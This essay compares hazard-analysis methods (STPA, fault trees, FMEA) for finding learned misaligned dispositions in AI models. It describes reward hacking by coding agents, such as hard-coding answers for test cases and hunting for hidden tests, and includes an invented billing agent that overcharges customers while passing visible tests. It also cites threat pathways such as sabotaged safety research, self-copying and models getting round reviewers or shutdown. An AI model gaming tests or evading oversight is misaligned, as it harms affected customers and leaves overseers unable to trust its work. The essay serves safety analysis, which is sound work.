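# STPA, Fault Trees and FMEA as Methods for Finding Misaligned Dispositions in Trained AI Models

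## Hazard analysis and learned dispositions: the background

In hazard analysis, safety engineers work out how a system could cause harm before it does. Aircraft makers, nuclear operators and chemical firms have practised it for decades, mostly on machines whose parts wear out, jam or snap. Developers have begun to apply it to large AI models, but a model can cause harm even when every part works, because of an unintended tendency it acquired in training. The older methods of hazard analysis start from things that break. A newer one, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from how people and machines control one another. It is not obvious which kind of method is more likely to find a harmful tendency in a trained model. The answer matters to anyone who has to carry out such an analysis or decide whether to trust one.

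In their STPA handbook for working engineers, Leveson and Thomas (2018) use *loss* for any outcome that the stakeholders will not accept, such as a death, a leaked file or a wrong charge on a customer's bill. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss under some worst-case conditions in its surroundings. They give the example of a nuclear plant. Whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends on the wind and on how close the nearest town is. The plant's engineers control neither of these, but they do control the release, so the release is the hazard. A valve that stuck and let the material out would be a *component failure*, a part ceasing to do what it was designed to do. That is one possible cause of the hazard, not a hazard itself, and an engineer who lists it as one narrows the search for causes too early.

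### Why the list of routes comes first

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry introduced the first formal ones in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and AI companies adopted the idea around 2024. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any of the most advanced reinforcement learning runs may continue. It treats a full safety case, with the rigour expected in aviation, as a goal.

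Engineers can test whether a particular safeguard stops a particular kind of trouble, but they can't directly test the claim that a system is safe enough. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes the common practice in safety engineering, which is to list the hazards and routes to harm first and then divide the safety argument into branches that cover them, with evidence in each branch that the safeguards there suffice. The conclusion then depends on two premises, that every listed route is blocked or very unlikely and that no important route is missing from the list. Evidence for the first premise doesn't support the second. If an analyst shows that routes A, B and C each have a one-in-a-million chance of ending in disaster, but nobody thought of route D, the real risk is roughly the risk from D.

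Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro argued that a *misaligned* model, one disposed to act against what its developers or users intend, could cause severe harm only if it could hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans can and also had enough *situational awareness*, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances. DeepMind then cited tests in which the model fell short. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers examined the argument for about a day a week over three months. They looked for severe harm that had not required stealth and found two cases. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent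 more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In each case, one change that nobody was trying to hide got through ordinary controls into a place where it could do enormous damage.

Knight Capital is the weaker example because its loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. DeepMind could also answer that both incidents were honest mistakes, while its case dealt with covert misalignment, though the reviewers could not tell from the case whether mistakes were in scope. But a misaligned model with permission to ship an update could cause harm by the same route as the CrowdStrike incident, and tests of top-level stealth reveal little about that route.

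Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has publicly addressed the same gap. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) describes eight pathways by which a misaligned model could lay the groundwork for a catastrophe, including deliberately poor work on safety research, weaknesses planted in code for later models to exploit, and a model copying itself to outside computers. The report acknowledges that many other pathways exist and that Anthropic does not think they are deeply understood. It claims only that the eight, along with others that the same safeguards would address, cover the vast majority of the risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists this as a numbered claim under the heading "Threat modeling is sufficient".

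A commentary on the August report, *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, describes expected catastrophic harm as the sum of harm through the listed pathways, harm through unlisted ones, and harm from deliberately engineered misalignment. The total is small only if harm through unlisted pathways is small, and the commentator found the argument for that unsatisfying because it seemed to rest on the company having thought as hard as it could. The complaint is fair, but it is hard to see what else anyone could offer, since no one can inspect pathways that no one has thought of. A developer can at least show how it searched, though in 2025 there was not much to show. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) examined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI and found workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting,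 but no systematic method for identifying hazards.

A search can also go wrong before it starts, when the analyst decides what counts as the system. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, notes that too tight a boundary leaves some risks out of the argument, while too wide a boundary makes the designer answer for things no one can control. For an AI model, the system could be the network alone, or the network together with its tools, its memory, the filters around it and the people who check its work. DeepMind's reviewers could not tell which of these the company meant.

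### Three ways of making the list

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst goes through a system's parts one at a time and writes down how each can fail and what happens as a result. In an electric kettle, for example, the thermostat can stick, so that the water boils away. The insulation on the cord can crack and give someone a shock. The lid can work loose and spill hot water on a hand. The analyst gives each failure a row in a table, usually with scores for how bad the effect is, how often the failure is likely to happen and how easily someone would notice it in time, and addresses the rows with the worst scores first. NASA relied on the method for much of its safety work from the Apollo programme until the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

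A fault tree runs in the opposite direction. The analyst puts one unwanted event at the top, say the kettle setting fire to the kitchen worktop, and works backwards to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all be present, and an OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough. The fire happens only if the kettle heats with no water in it AND the safety cut-out does not trip. The kettle can heat dry because someone switched it on empty OR because the thermostat stuck. The analyst can calculate the probability of the top event from the probabilities of the events at the bottom. If the kettle runs dry once in 1,000 uses and the cut-out fails once in 10,000, the two coincide once in 10 million uses, as long as neither makes the other more likely and they share no cause. Bell Laboratories developed the technique in 1962 for the launch controls of the Minuteman missile.

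Nancy Leveson developed STPA from her accident model, STAMP, in which losses come from inadequate control of a system's behaviour. She holds that accidents can happen without any part failing. STPA has four steps. The analyst first names the losses and hazards, then draws a *control structure*, a map of who or what controls each process, through which actions and with what feedback. Third, the analyst finds the circumstances in which each of those actions would create a hazard, and fourth, works out why that might happen. On an airliner, for example, the pilots and an automatic system can both command the wheel brakes, and one hazard is the aircraft leaving the runway. Braking contributes to that hazard if the command is missing after touchdown, comes too late, stops too soon, or comes during the take-off run. The analyst then looks for causes, such as a leaking hydraulic line or a computer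 wrongly registering that the aircraft is still in the air.

### How training leaves tendencies that nobody wrote

A large language model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called *weights*, which together determine what text the model is likely to produce next. The designer of a kettle can point to the thermostat and explain what it is for, but a model's developers cannot point to a line that contains a rule for fixing a bug or for being honest about a failed attempt.

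Engineers find the weights by *gradient descent*. They start with more or less random values, run the network on some examples and score the output. For each weight, they calculate whether a slight increase or decrease would improve the score, and by how much. Then they move all the weights a tiny step in the better direction and repeat the process a great many times with new examples. (The score usually measures error, so improving it means lowering it, which is why the method is called "descent".) The engineers' intentions affect the calculation only through the score, so if two kinds of behaviour score equally well, nothing in the procedure selects for the intended one.

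For coding agents, which use a language model to write and run code with little supervision, the score comes mostly from tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which the agent gets a copy of a software project and a description of a problem, and passing a hidden set of tests counts as solving it. A pass or fail doesn't show which weights were responsible for the result, so training makes all the steps in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable.

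Suppose that out of a hundred attempts at a very hard task, two solve it properly and six pass by some trick, such as returning exactly the answers the tests check for. Three-quarters of the successes are tricks, so most of the reinforcement goes to tricks. On an easy task, almost every honest attempt passes, so the trick has no advantage. After many rounds, the model may well use tricks on hard tasks but not on easy ones. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. Hiding the tests makes it more difficult but does not rule it out. *Coding or Cheating?* found frontier models searching system directories, installed packages and caches for a copy of the hidden tests or a newer, already corrected version of the code.

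A *learned disposition* is a tendency, acquired in training rather than written by anyone, to act in a certain way under certain conditions. It differs from a malfunction because no component has failed. A stuck thermostat has stopped doing its job, and replacing it solves the problem. A network with a bad disposition is computing exactly what its weights dictate, so restarting it changes nothing and every copy of the model has the same trait.

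Nor is it a capability. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) has the short version, in which a capability is what a system can do and a propensity is what it tends to do. The mathematics comes from Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. In the standard model of test-taking, the probability of success on a question is $\sigma(a(\theta - b))$. Here $\theta$ is the ability of whoever takes the test, $b$ is the difficulty of the question, $a$ sets how sharply the odds change around that difficulty, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a tendency, they multiply two such curves,

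$$\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta)),$$

and rescale the product so that it peaks at 1. Now $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only while it stays between the limits $b_l$ and $b_u$. Too much caution can spoil a task, and so can too little.

One of their examples shows why dispositions are hard to spot. A system that prefers red has to choose the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, the same slight preference doesn't change the choice. A tester who used only pairs like the second would see no errors and conclude that the system had no bias.

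Romero-Alvarado and his co-workers tried the model on six families of language models. Tendencies estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and tendencies and capabilities together predicted it better than either did alone. The experimenters had first pushed the language models towards one extreme or the other, so the result concerns induced tendencies, and the ones that training leaves behind may be less tidy. The result is still decent evidence that a disposition is stable enough to measure.

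Measuring a disposition takes more than one bad output. *SpecBench* (2026) compares how often coding agents pass tests they can see with how often they pass hidden ones, and finds that the gap widens as tasks get more complex. Harder tasks could widen the gap by leading to more reward hacking or to more mistakes. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is not in itself evidence of reward hacking, and some of SpecBench's gap may be plain error. Other behaviour in SpecBench is harder to explain as error, such as agents that memorised the visible tests in a lookup table and never built the program.

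*Countdown-Code* uses a stricter measure. It includes only solutions that pass the visible tests and reports the share that a monitor confirms as cheating, for instance because the code contains values copied from the tests. Excluding failed attempts helps separate a model's disposition to cheat from its capability. If failed attempts were included, a model too weak to pass any test would have a cheating rate of zero and appear honest.

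### The billing agent

An invented company gives the methods something to work on. All its figures are fictional, and round so that the arithmetic stays easy.

The company sells subscriptions, and a coding agent maintains its billing software. The agent makes 10,000 changes a year, of which 500 are hard. Its training rewarded passing tests. On one in five of the hard changes, or 100 a year, it writes code that passes the visible tests (the ones it can read while it works) but doesn't do the job.

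In one of those 100, the company might want customers who switch plans mid-month to pay for each plan in proportion to the days they had it. Discount and refund rules complicate this, and the visible tests check the bills of three made-up customers. The agent writes code that recognises those three and returns the expected amounts, but charges every other customer who switches for a full month of both plans. The loss is wrong charges to customers. The hazard is that the software in use calculates charges that differ from what customers owe, and it can be present without causing a loss until a customer switches plans mid-month.

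Nobody dies from wrong charges, and they would not appear in a report confined to catastrophes. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a wrongly specified goal becomes a hazardous event only once the damage runs into billions, and if so, who decides. Under Leveson and Thomas's definition, stakeholders decide what counts as a loss, and a company that has to refund its customers and explain itself to a regulator will count wrong charges as one.

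Automated tests and a human reviewer check the agent's changes before they reach customers. The tests catch 90% of ordinary defects, such as a misplaced decimal point, and the reviewer catches 80% of the rest, so 2 out of every 100 get through. Nothing in this system is broken. The agent runs as its training left it, the tests report their results correctly, and the reviewer checks every change with the same care.

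The invented agent cheats on 1% of all its changes and 20% of the hard ones. For comparison, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on AI models, gives a rate of 8.0% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026. That is the share of runs in which the agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Scenarios written to measure cheating may not resemble a year's work on billing software, so the figure is useful only as a check on the order of magnitude.

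## Leveson's argument and whether it reaches learned dispositions

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has argued for decades that older methods of hazard analysis rest on too narrow a view of accidents, in which a broken part sets off a chain of events that ends in a loss. On this view, engineers prevent accidents by making parts sturdier, adding spares and putting barriers between events. Leveson objects that accidents can also happen when no part has failed. Her objection matters for trained models because a learned disposition involves no broken part. But it doesn't by itself show that a method built on it can find a disposition inside a neural network.

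### When engineers can analyse a system part by part

An engineer can find the weight of an aircraft by weighing the engines, wings and fuselage separately and adding the results. Engineers usually estimate reliability similarly, by combining figures for the separate parts. Leveson and Thomas list four conditions for this to work, and say that FMEA and fault trees depend on all of them.

Failure probabilities can be multiplied together only if the parts fail independently. One battery manufacturer calculated that cells in its aircraft batteries would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The aircraft had a ventilation system to clear the smoke, but the same battery fault shut down the unit that powered it. Multiplying the chance of a battery fault by the chance of a ventilation fault would have given far too low a figure for the chance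 of both.

Each part also has to behave the same way alone as it does in the whole. The University of Graz has a flight simulator with the same rudder pedals as the real aircraft, but the pedals kept breaking only in the simulator. Its software left out the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to a stop, and without that cue the pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. Testing the pedals on their own would not have revealed this problem.

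There must be no feedback loops or other indirect effects. In 2012 a Tupolev airliner touched down softly in a crosswind in Moscow, and the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not activate, so the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, did not deploy. The pilots assumed the reversers would deploy as always and applied high engine power to stop sooner, which drove the aircraft forward into an embankment.

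Finally, the analyst must be able to examine interactions two at a time and combine the results. This condition fails when three or four factors together cause a problem but any two of them are harmless.

Software makes all four conditions harder to meet, since a single program may read from and give commands to dozens of parts and then respond to the effects of its own commands. It also doesn't wear out or stop at random. Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, published in April 2026, attributes most software-related losses to errors in the requirements. The developers misunderstood the machinery or what the software needed to do, or they overlooked a situation that later arose. The software then does exactly what they intended, but that behaviour is unsafe in that system. This makes it hard to give the software a failure rate, because an analyst could estimate how often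 the unsafe situation arises only after recognising that it can occur.

### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, apparently working normally, and nobody heard from it again. It sent no data during the descent, so the investigators had to work from designs, tests and code. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, published their findings in 2000. *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* leaves other causes open but expresses little doubt that the most likely one is that the descent engines shut down while the lander was still 40 metres above the ground.

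The lander had three legs, each with a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The software read each sensor 100 times a second and treated two positive readings in a row as a landing. The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while the lander hung from its parachute, and the movement made the sensors give a brief false signal. In tests this signal typically lasted 5 to 33 milliseconds, and any signal of 20 milliseconds or more was certain to produce two positive readings in a row.

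The software stored that result as a landing. About a minute later, at 40 metres, the radar reading enabled the engine shutdown. The software then checked for broken sensors, found none because the false signal had already ended, and acted on the stored result. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4.

Each part of this design had a sensible purpose. Engineers started the readings early to keep the load on the processor steady, because sudden changes in load had caused trouble on earlier missions. The check at 40 metres guarded against a faulty sensor. Engineers also tested the software with a sensor stuck in the "on" position, and the software correctly ignored it. The designers had prepared for a component failure, but the lander probably crashed because of the normal behavior of working sensors.

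The project had several chances to find the problem. The system-level requirements prohibited using the sensor data until the lander was close to the ground, but engineers left that sentence out of the detailed software requirements. In June 1997 a test of the legs showed the false signal. Two weeks later a team reviewed the code without the engineer responsible for the sensors. A year after that, a test with the flight software running might have exposed the problem, but the sensors were wired wrongly because of an error in a drawing. Technicians corrected the wiring and pushed up on the footpads to check it, but nobody unfolded the legs again. The bug appeared in a test of the next lander, when an engineer pressed a touchdown button too early, let go, and saw the engines cut out anyway. JPL describes the fix as a single line of code that reset the stored value.

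Leveson and Thomas end their short account of the accident by asking which components failed. They expect the answer "none", but the answer depends on which document the analyst takes as the standard. The software violated the system-level requirement, and the review board wrote that it "was not properly implemented", but the software did nothing wrong by its own specification. This dependence is awkward for any method that begins by asking how each part can fail.

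### The explosion at Moerdijk

Software played a smaller role, and people a larger one, in the explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, on 3 June 2014. Staff were restarting a unit after replacing its catalyst, the pellets that speed up the chemical reaction. The procedure included circulating ethylbenzene, a flammable liquid, over the pellets while heating it. Everyone believed that the liquid and the pellets would not react. According to *Explosions at Shell Moerdijk*, from the Dutch engineers' society KIVI, that belief came from a 1977 test at 130°C on the catalyst then in use. The formulation had changed since. Marsh (2023), in *Hydrogenation Reactor Catastrophic Failure*, adds that the supplier had not explicitly reported the new formulation and that nobody had repeated the test.

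Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* describes what happened next. (CAST is her method for investigating accidents and, like STPA, is based on STAMP.) The flow of ethylbenzene through the second of the unit's two reactors became unstable and twice fell almost to zero in the last hour, which left some of the pellets dry. The pellets did react with the ethylbenzene and gave off heat. The liquid carried the heat away where there was enough of it, but the pellets in the dry zones kept getting hotter, and the reactor had too few temperature sensors for anyone to notice. The heat set off another reaction, which produced gas.

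Meanwhile the liquid in a separation vessel rose above its limit. A protective device closed the outlet to the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out of the flare. The device worked as designed, but it also trapped the gas. The pressure relief system was not designed for such a fast rise in pressure. The reactor exploded, followed 20 seconds later by a separation vessel, and some of the debris landed 800 metres away. The blast and the burning pellets injured two people.

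The operators had turned up the heat because the restart seemed slow. They had no training in starting this plant, they expected alarms and pressure swings during a restart, and their instruments didn't show how fast the temperature was climbing. Leveson objects to accident reports that blame human error and stop there. The decision looks reckless in hindsight, and she thinks the useful question is why it made sense to the operators at the time.

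Leveson maintains that none of the plant's physical controls failed until the reactor and vessel gave way. That is fair if an undersized relief system counts as a design flaw rather than a failure, but Moerdijk supports her view of accidents better than it supports her method. She worked from the Dutch Safety Board's official report, which she describes as written from a failure point of view but praises for going well beyond a list of failures. Investigators who did not use STAMP had therefore already found the facts she needed. They also knew that an explosion had occurred, an advantage nobody has when analysing a plant in advance.

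### Safety as something to enforce

Leveson concludes from such cases that safety depends on how the parts of a system interact. Whether a valve is safe, for example, depends on what it is connected to. Making every part more reliable therefore can't guarantee a safe system and can even make it less safe, as at Moerdijk, where the device reliably closed the outlet that the gas had to escape through.

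Engineers can instead name the conditions that have to hold, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor, and make sure that something enforces each of them. Leveson calls these conditions *constraints*. A relief valve, a procedure, a manager or a government inspector can enforce one. In STAMP, a loss means that the controls did not enforce some constraint, and the analyst tries to work out how that could happen. In her 2026 paper, Leveson defines risk by the ability of the controls to enforce the constraints, rather than by the probability and severity of failures.

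Leveson calls this a paradigm change, though her current position is milder. She writes that the new approach "does not throw out the old assumptions" but extends them. A stuck valve can still violate a constraint, so engineers still have to deal with it, but a chain of failures becomes one kind of accident among several. She praises HAZOP, an established method in the chemical industry that looks for deviations from normal operation. She says scientific comparisons with it are only beginning, and she rests her case mainly on one trial at a fertiliser plant. She also allows that STAMP may turn out not to be the answer.

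The paper's only sentence about AI comes in a passage on human operators and predicts that AI in process control will make all their existing problems worse. Anyone who applies Leveson's argument to the dispositions of a trained model has to supply the connecting steps.

### What a fault tree can hold

Defenders of the older methods can reply that Leveson describes them too narrowly. An analyst can write "operator increases the heat too soon" or "requirement left out of the specification" in a box on a fault tree. The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely et al., US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1981) already distinguished failures from the wider category of faults. That category included *command faults*, in which a component operates properly but at the wrong time or place, for example because of a false signal from another part. Engines that shut down correctly in response to a false report of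 landing fit that description almost perfectly. Leveson herself co-wrote *Analyzing Software Safety* (1983), which extended fault trees to software.

Leveson's later view is much less favourable. *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis of space launch vehicles* (Rising and Leveson, 2018) states that fault trees cannot analyse design errors such as software bugs. It does accept that analysts can apply FMEA to a system's functions before anyone has designed the parts. The investigation of the Mars Polar Lander contradicts the paper's claim about fault trees.

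The lander carried a spare radio receiver and had software to switch to it if no command arrived for a set time. After landing, however, the countdown could start only once a command had arrived, so if the main receiver had failed during the descent, this part of the software would never have made the switch. Reviews and tests missed the error. Investigators found it after the lander was lost, when a fault tree led them to examine the code. The review board suggested that future projects consider building a fault tree before planning their tests.

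A fault tree had also come close to catching the fatal bug. Shortly before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior engineers drew one up for the descent, and it included a premature signal from the touchdown sensors. They raised this with Lockheed Martin, which had built the lander, and had no concerns after the company described the software and its testing. The team's final report is dated 1 December 1999, two days before the landing.

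The critics are therefore right that a fault tree can hold a design error. This one had the right branch, but its users dismissed it because they relied on an account of what the software would do. Leveson could answer that a control diagram should draw attention to inaccurate feedback from a contractor. But an STPA team that had listed the same scenario could have accepted the same assurance. The difficulty is greater with a trained model because its developers have no line of code to look for, whereas somebody at Lockheed Martin could have opened the code and found the missing one.

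Critics can also stretch the word "failure", as JPL's board did when it listed both bugs under the heading "failure mode". If the word covers every case in which something necessary didn't happen, every accident involves a failure by definition, and Leveson's claim that some don't becomes false. But this refutes the claim only by changing the meaning of a word, and it has a practical drawback. An analyst who asks how a sensor could stop working will think of a broken wire or a stuck contact. To find the bug in the lander, the analyst has to ask how a sensor could work normally and still cause a crash. Either question can go into an FMEA table or a fault tree, but the usual instructions prompt only the first. Leveson's best argument is therefore about which questions a method leads people to ask, and settling it requires trials in which different teams analyse the same system.

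### Three meanings of "emergent"

Leveson's observation that losses can happen without a failure applies readily to AI. Nothing is broken at the invented billing company, but its customers still receive wrong bills.

Leveson's explanation applies less well to learned dispositions. She says that software causes losses by doing what its developers intended, but nobody intended the billing agent to recognise three test customers and overcharge the rest. The closest thing to a requirement in its training was the score for passing tests, which the agent met. One could call that score a flawed requirement, as in the Mars Polar Lander case, but the two flaws are repaired differently. Once the lander's engineers knew what was missing, they could write it into the code. A developer who corrects the score makes honest work more likely to earn a reward, but then has to retrain the model and see how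 it behaves.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Roel Dobbe, draws lessons for AI from Leveson's field, system safety. Arguments for applying system safety to AI often rely on the idea that safety is an emergent property, and "emergent" has at least three meanings in discussions of AI.

Leveson calls a property emergent if it arises when parts interact and belongs to no single part. For example, a fire needs a spark, fuel and oxygen, and safe distances between aircraft depend on all the aircraft in the area and the people directing them. Neither example is mysterious, and air traffic controllers routinely plan for the second.

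AI researchers often call a trait emergent when it appears during training although nobody put it there. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions. This tendency existed in the model alone, without any tools, colleagues or customers, and the researchers could detect it by asking the model questions.

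In everyday speech, "emergent" often just means unexpected, which depends on the observer. A bolt that snaps without warning is not an emergent failure in Leveson's sense, but a failure caused by an interaction can be emergent even if an engineer predicted it.

At the billing company, the wrong charges are emergent in Leveson's sense because they require the agent's code, tests with only three customers, a reviewer who misses the trick, and a customer who switches plans mid-month. The agent's habit of cheating on hard changes emerged in training. Readers familiar with reward hacking should not be surprised by either the charges or the habit.

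Examining a model on its own can reveal misalignment. Betley et al. found misalignment this way, and Romero-Alvarado et al. used the same approach to measure tendencies. An argument that this is impossible might rest on two premises: that safety is emergent and therefore invisible to anyone who examines a single component, and that misalignment is emergent too. Each premise is defensible on some reading, but the argument fails because it shifts between meanings of "emergent".

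It would be a similar mistake to expect STPA to uncover a learned disposition because the disposition counts as emergent. Leveson and Thomas do write that STPA can be used for any system property, since STAMP applies to any emergent one. But analysts using STPA look for problems in what passes between the boxes on their diagram, and a model usually appears there as one box. The handbook also says that the method can identify "unknown unknowns" early. That may well be true of an interaction nobody had planned, such as the one between the gas and the flare outlet at Moerdijk, but not of an unknown tendency inside one of the boxes. The analyst can allow for such a tendency by asking what would happen if the model behaved badly, but the diagram doesn't show whether or when it will.

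Leveson's meaning and the AI researchers' meaning are connected, because a network is itself made of interacting parts. No single weight contains the habit of cheating. Each weight's effect on the output depends on a huge number of other weights, so the conditions for part-by-part analysis fail inside a model at least as badly as they do in a chemical plant, and an FMEA with a row for each weight would be useless. That part of Leveson's argument applies to learned dispositions, but her remedy does not work inside the model. To enforce constraints on interactions, engineers need parts with known jobs and identifiable commands passing between them. A chemical plant has these, but nobody has anything like a full map of them for a large language model.

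### The model or the system around it

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take one side of a long-running dispute in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, though they allow a few exceptions. Their best-known example for this view is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or money. A request for a persuasive email may look the same whether it comes from a marketing department or a fraudster, so the model often cannot distinguish the two. An email provider that can see the sender, links and recipients is better placed to stop the fraud.

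Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, reached a similar position by a different argument. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), she objected that AI developers had confused safety with alignment to human intentions. A system can do what its makers want and still hurt people, and she argued that assessors can't judge its risks without knowing the conditions in which it will operate. Dobbe likewise holds that the hazards of AI arise from technology, people and institutions together.

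The billing agent example supports much of this. If a student used the agent on a practice project, it might cheat just as often, but no customer would pay a wrong bill. Replacing it with a perfectly honest agent wouldn't guarantee correct bills. If a manager forgot to mention refunds in the instructions, the honest agent would write code that overcharges everyone who is owed one. The company can also prevent the loss without changing the model. An accountant could easily spot the overcharge by calculating bills by hand for 20 real customers who switched plans last month and comparing them with the new code's results.

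Others think that a sufficiently capable model's aims can decide the outcome in any deployment. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an influential version of the reasoning in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Whatever an agent's final goal, it will usually achieve more of it if it has more resources and if nobody switches it off or changes that goal. A capable model with the wrong goal would therefore have a reason to get round obstacles, including the people and software that check its work. Unlike the pressure in a reactor, which doesn't look for the weakest valve, such a model could choose the kind of change that each reviewer is worst at judging.

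Leveson's own definition is compatible with this. If risk depends on how well the controls can enforce the constraints, and that depends on what the model is trying to do, then the model's aims belong in any serious analysis of the system. But "any deployment" still goes too far, because a model that sorts photographs on a computer with no network connection has few ways to act on an aim, however bad. The claim is also stronger than the billing example needs. The agent in that example cheats to pass tests, but it has no plan for the company and does not try to influence the reviewer.

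This side is right, however, that the billing agent keeps its habit of writing code to satisfy the visible tests wherever it is used. If the company moves the agent to the software that decides which employees can open customer records, the accountant's check in the billing department no longer covers its work. The company then needs a new check, and every other company that uses the same model needs its own. Only a change to the model itself would remove the habit everywhere at once.

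The two sides are partly talking about different things. Safety is a property of the system, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but the model has dispositions that a tester can measure. The two sides still disagree about how much the system's safety depends on those dispositions, and the answer varies with what the model can do and what it has access to. For an agent that writes billing code under review, the surrounding checks probably matter more. Dispositions matter more as a model gets better at defeating checks, or as people stop making them.

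Leveson uses the Moerdijk accident to argue for looking at the whole system, but it is also a good reason to test the component. The new catalyst pellets, though not defective, had a tendency to react with ethylbenzene under certain conditions. Repeating the 1977 test in a laboratory might well have revealed this, without a diagram of the plant. It would not have revealed that a protective device further along would trap the gas, which Shell also needed to know. A company that replaces its coding agent with a newer version but relies on tests of the old one makes the same mistake Shell made with the pellets.

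## Applying FMEA and a fault tree to a learned disposition

An FMEA of the billing company's software process can treat the whole coding agent as one part, alongside the automated tests and the reviewer, without a row for each of the agent's weights. The analyst can then ask how the agent might fail. One way is by delivering code that does not do the job. Suppose the analyst knows that this happens in about 100 of the agent's 10,000 changes a year, but doesn't know why.

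### The FMEA row

The analyst rates severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10 in each row, then multiplies the three ratings to get a *risk priority number* between 1 and 1,000. The detection scale is easy to read backwards. *RPNs*, a guide from the engineering software maker PTC, assigns a 10 to the failures that people are least likely to detect.

The analyst rates wrong charges 8 for severity, 4 for occurrence because one change in a hundred is bad, and 2 for detection because the tests and the reviewer together stop 98% of ordinary defects. The risk priority number is 8 × 4 × 2 = 64. If the row for the agent taking the billing website offline scores 120, the company will deal with that failure first.

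The detection score of 2 is wrong. The agent wrote these 100 changes to pass the visible tests, so the tests catch none of them and only the reviewer could. If the analyst learns this and raises the detection score to 8, the risk priority number becomes 8 × 4 × 8 = 256, and the row moves above the one for the website.

| Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
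|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent delivers code that does not do the job | Wrong charges to customers | Unknown, presumed to be ordinary mistakes | 8 | 4 | 2 | 64 |
| Agent delivers code that does not do the job | Wrong charges to customers | Training rewarded passing the visible tests | 8 | 4 | 8 | 256 |

A score of 256 can't be read as four times the risk of 64, because the ratings are ranks, and a step from 2 to 3 need not mean as much as a step from 7 to 8. A serious failure that is easy to catch (8 × 4 × 2) also gets the same score as a trivial one that is hard to catch (2 × 4 × 8). The Automotive Industry Action Group suggested in its manual, AIAG (2008), that engineers stop using the score as their main measure of risk. According to Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number (RPN)*, the group and its German counterpart dropped it in 2019 in favour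 of a table that converts the three ratings into a priority level. That table would not have helped the billing company, because its analyst would still have used the wrong rating of 2.

### An effect with several possible causes

The row also doesn't identify the disposition until somebody fills in the cause. An agent could deliver useless code because it misread the request, forgot a refund rule or wrote to the tests. The method itself treats failure and cause separately. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) defines a failure mode as the manner in which a failure is observed, and defines its cause separately. An FMEA can therefore record the disposition as a cause, but the analyst has to know about it already. The cause also affects the ratings and the remedy. A forgotten refund rule might deserve the 2, while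 writing to the tests deserves the 8. Clearer instructions would help an agent that misreads requests but do little about one that writes to the tests.

One tendency can also appear in several rows. If the company moves the agent to the software that controls access to customer records, the analyst will add a row such as "lets the wrong employees open records". Nothing in the table connects that row with the one about billing, although the same tendency may cause both failures.

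An FMEA of a neural network is possible even if the network has no parts to list, because the Department of Defense's 1980 procedures let analysts work from functions instead of hardware. I-Connect007, an electronics trade publisher, recommends this functional approach when the details of a design are still open, and gives "memory lost" as an example of a functional failure. The analyst needs to know what the agent is for, but not how it works internally. The 1980 procedures exclude software, so applying them to a trained model goes beyond their stated scope. Analysts using this approach can only find failures of the functions they list, and an analyst who has never heard of reward hacking is unlikely to list "solves the task rather than the tests" as a separate function.

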